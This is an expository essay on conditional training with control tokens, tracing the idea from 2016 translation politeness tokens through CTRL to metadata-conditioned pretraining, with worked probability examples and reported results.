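# Conditional training with control tokens: its origins, its development and its slow use for safety in pretraining

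## What a control token is and how it changes what a model predicts

Conditional training trains language models on text in which each piece carries a special symbol, called a control token, that describes or grades it. The token might mark a passage as formal, as a page from Wikipedia, or as free of insults. After training, a user who wants text of that kind puts the token in front of the request, and the model continues with text similar to what followed the token in training. Researchers in machine translation were using the idea by 2016. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used it from the start of a small model's training, so that the model could learn from offensive text without imitating it. Developers of larger models were slow to adopt the method.

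### Next-token prediction

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at every position it gives a probability to each token that could come next. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, a paper about an early large model with control tokens, set out the standard mathematics. For a text x made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole into one factor per token:

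p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so as to make the following loss small, where the sum runs over every token of every document:

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.61 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred.

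Developers first run this procedure on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns grammar and most of its factual knowledge. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's parameters using people's judgements of its answers.

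The usual preparation of pretraining text discards each document's source, author, date and topic (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*). *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Apple executive Tim Cook, about whom the web holds both biographies and puns on his surname. The loss above treats the biographies and the puns alike, as it does a slur and a dictionary entry, because it measures only how well the model predicts what people wrote.

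### Adding the token

Conditional training puts one more item to the right of the bar. Write c for the control token:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

The rest of the mathematics stays the same, and the network need not change either, because the model conditions on a token at the front of a text as it does on any other earlier token. The formula predates large models. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, used it for a generator of film reviews, although they fed c into the network as a list of numbers at every step rather than placing it in the text. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models*, define the whole field of controllable generation as modelling P(Y | C), where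 C may be a sentiment, a storyline or a table of data, so conditional training is only one way of getting such a model.

In practice it takes four steps.

1. A labeller assigns a property to each segment of the training text. The labeller can be metadata (the web address a page came from), a hand-written rule, a classifier or another language model. A segment can be a document, a sentence or a line of code.
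2. A script inserts the matching control token directly before the segment.
3. The model trains on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.
4. At generation, the user or the developer's software supplies the token for the property it wants, and the model writes on from there.

Korbak and colleagues, for example, scored every sentence with a classifier for toxic comments and inserted a "good" or "bad" token depending on whether the score passed a threshold. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" token.

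One important choice in this recipe is whether the loss also covers the control tokens. Gao and colleagues left them out because they found in early trials that training on them slightly hurt the model's later performance. Fan and colleagues also left them out. Korbak and colleagues included them in the loss, so the model learns to write the tokens as well as read them. In their toxicity experiments, they had to set the probability of both tokens to zero while the model was generating.

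The other choice is how much text to leave without a token. A model that has only seen labelled text does badly on unlabelled text. When Gao and colleagues put a web address in front of every training document and then tested the model without one, it scored 28.8 on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 42.7 for a model with standard pretraining. To remedy this, they trained on plain text for the last tenth of the run. Fan and colleagues instead mixed in 10% plain text throughout training, and Korbak and colleagues left the token off a random 1% of sentences.

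### A corpus with two sources

An example with invented numbers shows how the token changes a prediction. It follows one that *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds from Wikipedia and Reddit. Suppose that 90% of a corpus is encyclopaedia text and 10% is hostile forum text, and that a certain insult is the next word with probability 0.0001 in the encyclopaedia and 0.02 in the forum.

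A plain model never sees the source. It has to average over the possibilities, weighting each source f by how probable the preceding text makes it:

p(next word | context) = Σ p(next word | context, f) · p(f | context)

With no context, the weights are just the shares of the corpus:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00209

Now let the text so far be hostile, hostile enough to raise the weight on "forum" from 0.1 to 0.8. That takes less than one might think. The odds have to move from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36, and two sentences that are each six times as common in the forum as in the encyclopaedia will do it (if they count as independent evidence). The probability of the insult becomes:

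0.2 × 0.0001 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.01602

That is nearly eight times as high, even though nobody asked for forum text. A model that receives the encyclopaedia token does not average over sources, so it gives 0.0001 in both cases. The method interests people who work on safety because whoever supplies the token controls the weight on each source. In a plain model, that weight "belongs to whoever writes the context", as Castillo and colleagues put it.

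The example oversimplifies in at least two ways. One is that it assumes the preceding words stop mattering once the source is fixed, but in real text they still matter. An encyclopaedia article on a libel trial quotes insults, and after a paragraph of abuse another insult is more likely under any token. The token removes the guess about the source, p(f | context), from the prediction, but the prediction still depends on p(next word | context, f), which a hostile writer can still influence through the context.

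The example also assumes a perfect labeller. Suppose instead that one segment in a hundred under the encyclopaedia token is really forum text. With no context, the probability of the insult roughly triples, to 0.0003. After the same hostile context, the factor of 36 also applies to the odds that the segment is mislabelled. The probability of mislabelling rises from 1% to about 27%, and the probability of the insult rises to 0.0054, which is a third of the plain model's figure and 54 times the clean one. A 1% labelling error therefore restores a good part of the context's influence that the token was meant to remove.

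### When a token does nothing

If the preceding text already reveals the property, the token adds no information, and the model can do equally well by ignoring it. Castillo and colleagues, who built a model around a large set of control signals, make this exact. Let C be the text so far, Y the segment to come and F the control token. The entropy H(Y|C) measures how uncertain Y remains, on average, for a reader who knows C. It is also a floor under the loss: no model that ignores the token can have an average loss per segment below H(Y|C), however large it is or however long it trains. For a model that uses the token the floor is H(Y|C,F). The distance between the floors is the conditional mutual information:

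H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F) = I(Y;F|C)

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Y and F are independent given C. In that case, training does not push the model to use the token, and a user who supplies the token later has no reason to expect an effect.

In the two-source example, if we count only whether the next word is the insult, the formula gives a gap of about 0.0043 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) with no context. The gap falls to about 0.0002 once the text so far has made "forum" 99% certain. A token at the head of a long document therefore affects predictions mainly near the start, because the text itself soon shows what the token indicates. This may be part of the reason why Korbak and colleagues got substantially better results with a token before every sentence or line than with one per document. Each new token adds some information because the labeller has already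 read the sentence that the model is about to predict.

Both of those figures are tiny, even though the token behind the larger one makes the insult about twenty times less likely. Average loss is therefore a poor measure of how well a token controls rare behaviour. Fan and colleagues found a similar result at a more realistic scale, in 1.5-billion-parameter models each trained on 100 billion tokens. Only web addresses sped up training; topic labels, format labels and scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. The topic and format labels still steered what the model wrote effectively.

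Giving a model wrong labels is an easy way to check that it has come to depend on them. Ficler and Goldberg measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. Their model scored 24.4 without labels and 23.3 with correct ones. When they reversed the label for whether a review is written in a personal voice, it scored 27.5, worse than with no labels.

A model trained with control tokens can lose their benefit when they are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial text from 32 related grammars, defined by five two-way choices. Some models were trained with tokens that named the choices and some without, and the tokens were hidden in half of the labelled models' training examples. Supplying the tokens at test time lowered the loss substantially. Without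 them, the labelled models had the same average loss as the unlabelled ones, so training with tokens had not made them better predictors in general.

The labelled models did much worse on short prompts. Given the first five tokens of a sequence, the unlabelled model completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while the model trained with all five labels never did. With 25 tokens, the rates were 82% and 83%. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of sum as in the two-source example. A model that receives the source in training learns to predict text given the source, but gets much less training in working out the source from the text. This matters less with a long prompt, which makes the source easy to work out.

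It is unclear how far this carries over to natural language. Fan and colleagues found that web addresses helped mainly when the prompt included five worked examples (an average score of 47.8, against 46.7 for standard pretraining). With no examples, the scores were almost equal (46.9 and 46.7), but performance did not collapse as it did with the artificial grammars.

A related limit applies when no user supplies a token and the model has to choose its own. Its guess can depend only on the text so far, so it adds no information to that text, and Castillo and colleagues show that the loss floor returns to H(Y|C). Training still produces a model whose output changes with the token when a user supplies one.

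### Prompts, filtering and feedback

Three other ways of influencing a model's output are easy to confuse with control tokens.

A prompt in ordinary words ("answer politely") relies on whatever associations the model formed during training, whereas a developer deliberately creates a control token's association, segment by segment, in the training data. The distinction is not absolute. Gao and colleagues found that starting with the address en.wikipedia.org made even a standard model's output less toxic, although the effect was stronger in the model trained with addresses.

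Conditional training keeps unwanted text in the training data and marks it with a control token, whereas filtering removes the text, so the model learns nothing from it, good or bad.

Conditional training teaches a model only to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning from feedback assigns scores to text the model writes and shifts its behaviour towards higher scores. This normally happens after pretraining and requires no token from the user.

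## Origins in translation, summarisation and review writing, 2016 to 2018

German has two common words for "you", the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie*. An English sentence often doesn't show which one a German speaker would use, so a translation program has to guess. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, let the user choose by adding a token for the familiar or polite form to the English sentence. They called this token a side constraint.

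### Politeness tokens for film subtitles

In neural translation systems of that time, an encoder turned each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation word by word. At each step the decoder weighted the source words afresh, a mechanism called attention. Sennrich and colleagues put their token at the end of the English sentence without changing the network, so attention could weight the token like any other source word. In the notation of the previous section, the translation y depends on the source x and the token c, as p(y | x, c), and c supplies information that x usually lacks.

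The training data came from OpenSubtitles, a large collection of translated film subtitles. Nobody had marked these for politeness, so Sennrich and colleagues wrote rules that labelled each German sentence with the help of a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure:

- A sentence with an imperative verb is informal. The polite way to say "call me back" is *Rufen Sie mich zurück*, which avoids the true imperative *Ruf*.
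- A sentence with a pronoun of address takes the class of that pronoun.
- *Sie* with a capital is normally the polite "you", and *sie* without one means "they". At the start of a sentence the capital proves nothing, so there the rule counts *Sie* as polite only if the English contains "you" or "your".
- A sentence that matches both classes is informal, because the rule for *Sie* at the start of a sentence was the least reliable.
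- Everything else is neutral.

They labelled whole sentences because a polite form may have no counterpart in the English. For example, no word in "call me back" corresponds to *Sie*. Of 5.58 million sentence pairs, the rules marked 0.48 million as polite and 1.09 million as informal, leaving about 4 million (72%) as neutral.

### Marking half of the examples at random

It would probably have worked badly to use these labels in the obvious way, with the polite token on every polite sentence, the informal token on every informal one, and no token on neutral sentences. Sentences without a token would then never contain a form of address, so a user who supplied no token could expect translations that avoid *du* and *Sie*. Sentences with a token would always contain one, so a user who set a whole film to "polite" could expect *Sie* to appear in lines that need no pronoun.

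Sennrich and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing at random which sentences to mark. They gave each labelled sentence its token with probability 0.5, so that the model would not depend too heavily on the token and would still translate well without one. They also gave each neutral sentence a token with probability 0.5, choosing polite or informal at random. Because the probability was the same for every sentence, the presence of a token did not indicate whether the German contained a form of address.

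If the random tokens divide evenly between polite and informal, then in one pass through the corpus the polite token appears on about 0.24 million polite sentences and about a million neutral ones. Only one in five sentences with the polite token has a polite form of address, whereas under the obvious scheme all of them would. The model can therefore learn that if the German needs a form of address, it should be the polite one. Users want this rule because it lets them use one setting for a whole document.

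They also chose again at random, on each pass through the data, which labelled sentences would carry their token. Training took about nine passes. If a sentence has a 50% chance of carrying its token on each pass, all but 0.4% of the labelled sentences will have appeared both with and without it after nine passes. In preliminary tests, including the tokens this way did not make ordinary translation worse.

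The later recipes described in the previous section serve the first of these purposes by leaving between 1% and 10% of the text without a token. The random marks on neutral text deal with a separate problem, which arises whenever a property applies to only some of the text.

### What the politeness token changed

The main test used 2,000 subtitle sentences whose English contained a form of "you". The same trained model translated them four times, with only the token changed. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation.

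| Token supplied | Neutral | Polite | Informal | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 351 | 1,471 | 20.7 |
| Polite, on every sentence | 208 | 1,728 | 64 | 17.9 |
| Informal, on every sentence | 141 | 28 | 1,831 | 20.2 |
| Same label as the human translation | 161 | 567 | 1,272 | 23.9 |
| (Human translation itself) | 429 | 524 | 1,047 | – |

With the polite token, 96% of the translations were polite or neutral, and with the informal token, 98% were informal or neutral. Counting neutral translations as successes is reasonable when a sentence needs no pronoun. If they are not counted as successes, the figures fall to 86% polite and 92% informal. The same rules labelled the training data and judged the output, so any systematic error in them would go unnoticed.

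BLEU compares the output with a human translation, so it avoids this weakness. When the token matched the human translator's choice, the score rose by 3.2 points, from 20.7 to 23.9. Forcing politeness on every line lowered the score by 2.8 points, since most of the human translations were informal. The 23.9 is a kind of upper bound, because the experimenters took the token from the human translation. It reflects the gain for a user who already knows which form is right.

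A second test, on 2,000 random subtitle sentences, checked the random marking. Without a token, 1,385 of the translations were neutral, compared with 1,386 with the polite token and 1,365 with the informal token. The tokens switched translations between *du* and *Sie* without adding many pronouns where none belonged.

The source text sometimes outweighed the token, an early real example of the limit described in the previous section. The model translated "You foolish boy" as *Du dummer Junge*, in the familiar form, whichever token it received, because neither "foolish" nor "boy" is likely in polite speech. A human translator would probably have done the same.

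Sennrich and colleagues expected the method to work also for tense, dialect, register and the gender of the speakers, and wrote that it required only "that the feature can be annotated reliably".

### Voice, target language and subject matter

Other researchers adopted the token within months. Yamagishi, Kanouchi and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling the Voice of a Sentence in Japanese-to-English Neural Machine Translation*, used it to choose between the active and passive voice. They used a parser to label the voice of the main verb in each English sentence, across about 828,000 sentence pairs from scientific papers, and added the matching token to the end of each Japanese sentence. They checked 200 outputs by hand in each of four settings and found that, on average, 85.0% had the requested voice.

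Some sentences, such as "telomerase activity is high", have no passive form in English, and the model rightly left them unchanged. But it also failed to put "detect" into the active. That verb appears in the training data 468 times in the active and 2,858 times in the passive, and an active sentence needs a subject, which the Japanese often omits. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that the model had too few examples to learn what the subject should be. A token works least well when the training data contain few examples of the requested property with similar content.

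In the same experiments, the gain depended on how the token was chosen. Tokens that matched the voice of the human translation raised BLEU from a baseline of 20.53 to 21.26. Yamagishi and colleagues also tried predicting the voice from the Japanese, using whichever voice was more common for that verb in the training data. These predictions matched the human translation only 63.7% of the time, and BLEU fell slightly below the baseline, to 20.42.

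Google applied the idea on a much larger scale. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single model on many language pairs and placed a token at the start of each source sentence to specify the target language. Labelling took no extra work, because the languages of every sentence pair were already recorded. When all of a model's pairs had English as their target, they left the token out because it would have added no information.

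One model with 255 million parameters covered twelve language pairs that had previously needed twelve models totalling 3 billion parameters. Its BLEU scores were 5.6% lower on average, and a larger version with 650 million parameters narrowed the gap to 2.5%. The company was already using multilingual models like these in production when the paper appeared.

More surprisingly, a model trained to translate between English and Portuguese and between English and Spanish could also translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish when given the Spanish token, though it had never seen those two languages paired. Johnson and colleagues had expected this not to work at all. Direct translation scored 24.75, well below the 30.91 for translating through English with two separate models. Between Spanish and Japanese, which are much less alike, it scored 9.14, against 18.00 through English. The token had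 evidently come to mean "write Spanish", partly independently of the source language it had accompanied in training.

Johnson and colleagues also fed in a weighted mixture of two language tokens. The output usually switched from one language to the other when the weights were about equal, rather than blending them. With Russian and Belarusian, it passed through Ukrainian between the two. Sometimes the switch came in the middle of a sentence. Johnson and colleagues suggest that attention to the token fades as the decoder proceeds, so the words already written determine the language of the next ones. The previous section derived the same fading influence for a token at the start of a long document.

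The results for subject matter were less clear. For *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), Kobus, Crego and Senellart of the translation company SYSTRAN used 4.3 million English–French sentence pairs from six fields: information technology, literature, medicine, news, parliamentary debates and tourism. They labelled each pair according to the collection it came from. In one version, they added a token for the field to the end of the English sentence, as with politeness. In the other, they added the label to each word's vector as a few extra numbers, so the text contained no token.

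Compared with a model trained on the same data without labels, the single token raised BLEU in four fields and lowered it in two, with an average gain of only about 0.1. The label on every word raised it in all six, by between 0.26 and 0.92 points. The token may have helped much less here than it did for politeness partly because a sentence's field is usually clear from its wording, as in "All injections of Macugen will be administered by your doctor". That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same information helped when it was attached to every word. Even in the Macugen sentence, the unlabelled model translated "administered" as if the injections were on the doctor's agenda, while the model with labels on every word translated it correctly.

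Kobus and colleagues then used a classifier to predict the field of each sentence. It was right between 83% and 98% of the time, and the model with a label on every word still beat the unlabelled model in every field. A predicted label adds no information to the sentence, but in practice a network does not extract all the information in its input, so an accurate prediction can still help. The harm from a wrong label varied widely. Texts on information technology lost 14.18 points under the tourism label, while parliamentary debates lost 0.39 under the news label.

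### Length and content of summaries

The length of a summary is trivial to label. Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, trained a model to write headlines using 3.6 million pairs of opening sentences and headlines from news stories, and gave it each headline's length in bytes (roughly, characters). They tested two versions, neither of which used a token. Before each word, one version gave the decoder the number of bytes remaining. The other multiplied the desired length by a learned vector and stored the product in the decoder's memory at the start, so the network had to track the remaining length itself.

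Both versions learned to keep to a requested length. When the second was asked for a 30-byte headline on a story about bird flu in Turkey, its nine candidates ran from 28 to 32 bytes, while a standard model's ran from 32 to 57. Kikuchi and colleagues also tested two methods that did not change the training but cut off or discarded headlines of the wrong length, an early case of generation-time steering. They measured quality with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences shared with human summaries. At 75 bytes, the version with the running count scored 26.73 on single words, and the other two methods scored 25.87 and 26.01. At 30 bytes there was no significant difference, which they attribute to the training data. Headlines there averaged 30% of the sentence's length, and a 30-byte headline had to be about half that proportion.

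In *Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Fan, Grangier and Auli at Facebook used tokens in the text to control a summary's length and two other properties. They used 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a summary of several sentences. They sorted the summaries by length into ten groups of roughly equal size and put a token for each summary's group in front of its article. A second kind of token named a person or place that the summary should mention, and a third named the news outlet whose style it should follow.

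To label people and places, they first ran an ordinary summariser over the training articles, then chose names that appeared in the human summary but not in the machine's. The model would have learned nothing from a token for a name that the summary would have included anyway.

The model was tested on 100 articles by requesting, in turn, each name that occurred in the first three sentences. The requested name appeared in 61% of the summaries, against 15% for the ordinary model. For names from anywhere in the article, the rates were 34% and 8%, so the token was much less reliable for a minor figure near the end of a story. When the model was given the length group of the human-written summary, its ROUGE score on single words rose from 37.73 to 39.16. The token for the news outlet made no real difference to the score (37.68), though there were only two outlets and the summaries changed somewhat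 in style.

The tokens helped even when no reader chose their values. With the length group and outlet fixed at the settings that worked best on separate test data, the score on the original articles rose from 38.23 to 39.75. Fan and colleagues explain that a model that does not have to predict the length can use more of its capacity for the content.

They also claim that their token controls length more effectively than the earlier method of Kikuchi and colleagues, but the evidence is weak. On the shared test at 75 bytes, their model scored 30.00 and the older one 25.87. However, their model scored 29.88 without the length token, so the token added only 0.12 points and the rest of the advantage came from a better summariser. The comparison does support the more modest claim that a plain token can be added to a strong model without special machinery.

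### Six properties of film reviews

Translation and summarisation both start from a text that fixes most of the content. Ficler and Goldberg's generator produced sentences of film reviews without a source text, using only a list of six properties. Two concerned content: the reviewer's verdict and the theme (plot, acting, production, effects or other). The other four concerned style: length, whether the writer was a professional, whether the voice was personal, and whether the sentence was descriptive.

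The labels came from about a million reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes, split into 2.77 million sentences. The site recorded the score and whether the reviewer was a critic, and simple rules determined the other labels. A sentence was labelled personal if it contained "I" or "my", and descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives. Its theme was assigned using lists of words such as "storyline" and "cast".

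The network received these labels as numbers alongside every word, rather than as tokens in the text. Each of the six values had a learned vector of 20 numbers. The network must be built to receive these vectors, but their signal is as present at the fortieth word as at the first.

The labels lowered perplexity by only about one point but strongly affected the output. All the sentences requested as personal contained "I" or "my", and between 92% and 99.9% of the sentences for each theme matched the word lists. As with the politeness rules, these checks use the same rules that made the labels, so they show that the model learned the rules, but not necessarily that it learned what a personal voice is.

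Human evaluation gave less favourable results. Given one sentence meant to be professional and one meant to be colloquial, judges identified the professional one in 72.1% of pairs. They distinguished positive from negative sentences in 86.3% of pairs, but did worse when one sentence was meant to be neutral. The labels were part of the problem, because every sentence was given the score of its whole review, so even a compliment in a bad review was labelled negative. The judged sentences were also a favourable selection, since Ficler and Goldberg generated 1,000 for each combination of properties and kept the most probable.

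Ficler and Goldberg then tested whether conditioning was needed at all, since a developer who wants short, positive, personal sentences could instead train an ordinary model only on such sentences. For each of four lists of properties, they trained a series of these dedicated models, narrowing the data by one more property each time. In two of the four series, the dedicated model did better at first, when it had to match only one to three properties and still had plenty of data. As more properties were added, its training data became scarce and the single conditioned model overtook it.

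Kobus and colleagues had seen the same thing in translation. Their literary collection had only 35,000 sentence pairs, and a model trained on it alone scored 20.25. A model trained on all six fields scored 29.81 on the same test, and adding labels to every word raised the score to 30.73. Most of what a model must learn about French is common to literature and tourism, and a model trained on a single field has to learn it from that field's small share of the data.

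In their last experiment, Ficler and Goldberg tested a combination of properties that was missing from the training data. They removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, and trained the model again. The data still contained hundreds of thousands of personal sentences and of sentences about plots. When asked for both properties, the model wrote sentences that were all personal, and 82.4% of them were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on the combination. No dedicated model could have been trained for this request, because no sentences in the data had both properties. The result suggests that models can generalise to new combinations, though imperfectly, at least for two properties as simple as these.

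### Who proposed the method, and when

Giving a language model information beyond the preceding words is older than the control token. Mikolov and Zweig (2012), in *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, supplied each word together with a vector that described the topics of the last 50 words. This lowered perplexity on a standard set of newspaper text from 124.7 to 113.7. Earlier researchers had usually divided their training text by topic and trained a separate model on each part. Mikolov and Zweig wanted to avoid splitting up the data, and a similar problem later caused the dedicated models to fall behind.

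Their model ranked candidate transcriptions for a speech recogniser rather than generating text. It computed the topic from the text itself, so users did not choose it, but they noted that the vector could also describe something outside the text, such as a user's interests. Sennrich and colleagues cite this work as a precedent and point out that rule-based translation programs had offered users a politeness setting since the 1990s.

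Free-standing generators that write to order also predate their best-known example, by Ficler and Goldberg (2017), who credit Lipton, Vikram and McAuley (2015) and Tang and colleagues (2016) with earlier generators that wrote reviews for a given category or rating. Ficler and Goldberg added control of several aspects of style at once, using rules to derive the labels from the text.

The use of a control token in the text dates from June 2016, when Sennrich and colleagues presented their paper on politeness at a conference in San Diego. Later papers support this date. Yamagishi and colleagues and Kobus and colleagues both describe their tokens as extensions of the politeness work, and Johnson and colleagues and Fan and colleagues cite it as a forerunner. These citations show where the researchers found the idea, but an older, forgotten use remains possible. Sennrich and colleagues presented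 the automatic labelling of the German side of the data as their main novelty, because it let them target one specific feature of language, and treated the placement of the token as a minor difference in modelling.

A participant in a 2023 forum discussion said that conditional training was first proposed in the late 2010s. That date is right for putting a control token in the text, if 2016 counts as late. It is several years too late for the general idea of conditioning on side information, and slightly too late for generators that write to a specification. In the translation and summarisation work, the token was part of a source text that the encoder read, while the film-review generator used neither a source text nor a token. CTRL, in 2019, was the first large general language model with the token in the same stream of text that it learned to continue.

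## CTRL and the use of document sources as control tokens

In 2019, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce pretrained a general language model, CTRL, with control tokens. It had 1.63 billion parameters and was, by their account, the largest language model publicly released at that point.

### One code in front of every sequence

The team trained CTRL on 140 GB of text. Most of it came from Wikipedia, the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news archives, 45 discussion boards on Reddit and a large set of web pages. They gave each source a name, called a control code. Most of the codes are ordinary words, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews, Horror (a board for scary stories) and Legal (a board for legal advice). The web pages have the code Links.

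A script joined the texts into one stream and cut it into sequences of 256 tokens for one version of the model and 512 for another. It put the source's code in front of every sequence, so the Books code appears hundreds of times in a long novel. This repetition keeps the code's influence from fading over a long document, because the model processes each sequence without the text before it.

Some sources also have secondary codes, which follow the code for the source and narrow it. An Amazon review has "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0, a Reddit post has "Title:" or "Text:", and a web page has its full address. In one of the paper's samples, the model was given the codes for a review rated 1.0 and wrote a complaint about a flimsy case and a screen protector that did not fit.

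Unlike Sennrich and colleagues, Keskar and colleagues left no text unlabelled. CTRL always conditions on a code, and the user has to choose one.

### Labels that came with the text

The Salesforce team needed no parser, classifier or annotators to label the training text, because anyone who collects a corpus knows which site or archive each text came from, and the Amazon reviews already had customers' star ratings. The control code for the source takes up one token in each sequence of 256 or 512, less than half a percent of the training text.

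Labels that describe a document's content can take far more computation to produce than labels that give its source. In a later experiment, Gao and colleagues had a language model write a topic of two or three words for every document in their corpus. This took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

Labels that come with the documents cover only what somebody has already recorded for another purpose. Websites record dates and star ratings, but not whether a passage is insulting or misleading. A star rating is a judgement of the product, not the writing. Reddit scores come closer, because readers vote on the posts themselves. Keskar and colleagues collected these scores along with the posts but did not turn them into control codes.

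### A knife, three summits and a diet

The paper demonstrates the codes by giving the model the same opening words under different codes. Under Horror, "A knife" leads to a stabbing and a weeping spider. Under Reviews, the result is "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0. "My neighbor is" leads to a complaint about a jerk under Relationships and a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal.

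Web addresses allow finer control because users can invent them. The team made up three addresses for CNN stories about a meeting between the US president and the British prime minister, identical except for the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair when the year was 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron when it was 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May when it was 2018. It must have learned the link between years and office-holders from real addresses and the pages that followed them, since nobody had programmed it.

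An address makes the text resemble what CNN would publish on that date, but does not make it accurate. The first address is dated September 2007, three months after Blair left office, and the 2018 story attributes Britain's decision to leave the European Union to Trump.

In two further samples, the team paired a control code with a prompt that did not match it. In the first, they gave the model the Diet code and a sentence about losing weight, laid out like the translation data with an English line and its German version. The model continued with alternating English and German sentences on the same subject. Under the Translation code, successive lines had not formed a coherent text, because the translation data consisted of shuffled single lines. In the second, they gave it the Politics code and a French title, and it wrote a French political post, although the team had found no such posts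 in the training data.

These samples are almost all the paper's evidence for control. Keskar and colleagues did not count how often the output matched the code, ask people to judge it, or train a second model on the same text without codes. Ficler and Goldberg had taken such measurements for their film reviews. Samples also reveal little about rare behaviour. The team recommends generating text by nearly always taking the most probable next token, with a penalty for repetition. This shows a model's typical response to a code but tends to hide an insult that might appear once in a thousand texts.

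### Working back from a text to its source

Every training sequence belonged to exactly one source, so the model can also estimate which source is most likely to contain a given text. Keskar and colleagues call this source attribution, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that the model gives to text x under code c, and computing it takes one run of the model per code. The second is the prior, the probability of the source that c represents before anyone looks at the text.

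Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sentence of ten tokens has an average loss of 3.0 per token under Legal and 3.2 under Finance. The total losses differ by 2, so the sentence is e², or about 7.4, times as probable under Legal. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, Legal has a probability of 88%. If Finance has twenty times as much text and the prior reflects this, Legal's probability is only 27%. Keskar and colleagues found that priors based on the amount of text favoured the large sources too heavily, so they treated all sources as equally likely.

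The results are plausible for distinctive texts. The model ranked the legal advice board first for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." and Project Gutenberg first for the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet. But small changes to a text can alter the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top three were the boards for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, a board for simple explanations came first and the conspiracy board dropped out of the top three. The paper gives nine examples of these rankings but no accuracy rate, although the team could have measured one on held-back texts whose sources it knew.

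Keskar and colleagues warn that the model learns only which statements tend to occur in which sources, not whether an association is "good or bad, right or wrong, true or false". Opposing claims often occur in the same discussions, and the science board is among the top three sources for all four of the paper's sentences about global warming, whether they deny or affirm it.

The warning also applies to generation, because a control code for a source conditions the model on everything typical of that source. Someone who uses the Wikipedia code to avoid insults also gets an encyclopaedia's tone and subject matter, and CTRL has no code for a forum post without insults.

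### Misuse without a code for harm

The CTRL paper discusses misuse at length. Before releasing the model, the team asked experts at the Partnership on AI, which works on responsible uses of AI, to review their plans. The team also worked through ways the model could be used maliciously. They published it with a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and an address where users could report how they were using it. They chose to release everything partly because they thought researchers' self-imposed moratoriums had a poor record.

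These measures all apply to the model's users and don't change what it writes. No control code marks text as abusive or false. The conspiracy board and the science board each have a code, so users can request either kind of text equally easily.

Grover, an earlier system that used document metadata, did have a safety purpose. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented the system, which writes a news article from a headline. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) describes Grover's articles as complete with metadata such as a title and publication date.

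Grover's developers wanted to understand machine-written propaganda so that they could detect it. People found its disinformation more trustworthy than disinformation written by humans. The best other detectors distinguished Grover's articles from real news with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover reached 92%. The metadata helped the model write convincing fakes for this research, but were not used to prevent it from writing them.

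CTRL soon had a specialised successor in *PatentTransformer-2* (Lee and Hsiang, 2020), which trained models on US patents with tags for the title, abstract and claims. Other tags made the model generate one part from another, so an inventor could start with a few words, generate a title, and go on to an abstract and claims.

### Web addresses as a way to train faster

According to Gao and colleagues, other researchers conditioned language models on dates, languages and web page markup over the next few years. Gao and colleagues asked whether metadata could make pretraining more efficient. Their method, MeCo, puts the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% is the plain-text stage described earlier, which they call the cooldown.

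The cooldown adds no training time. It continues the run on new documents, with the same schedule for the size of the parameter updates. Gao and colleagues compared it with other ways of including plain text, using models with 1.6 billion parameters, each trained on 160 billion tokens:

| Training text | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Plain text only | 55.7 |
| Website name on every document | 50.3 |
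| Names on 90% of documents, mixed with plain text throughout | 56.4 |
| Names for the first 90% of training, then plain text (MeCo) | 56.7 |

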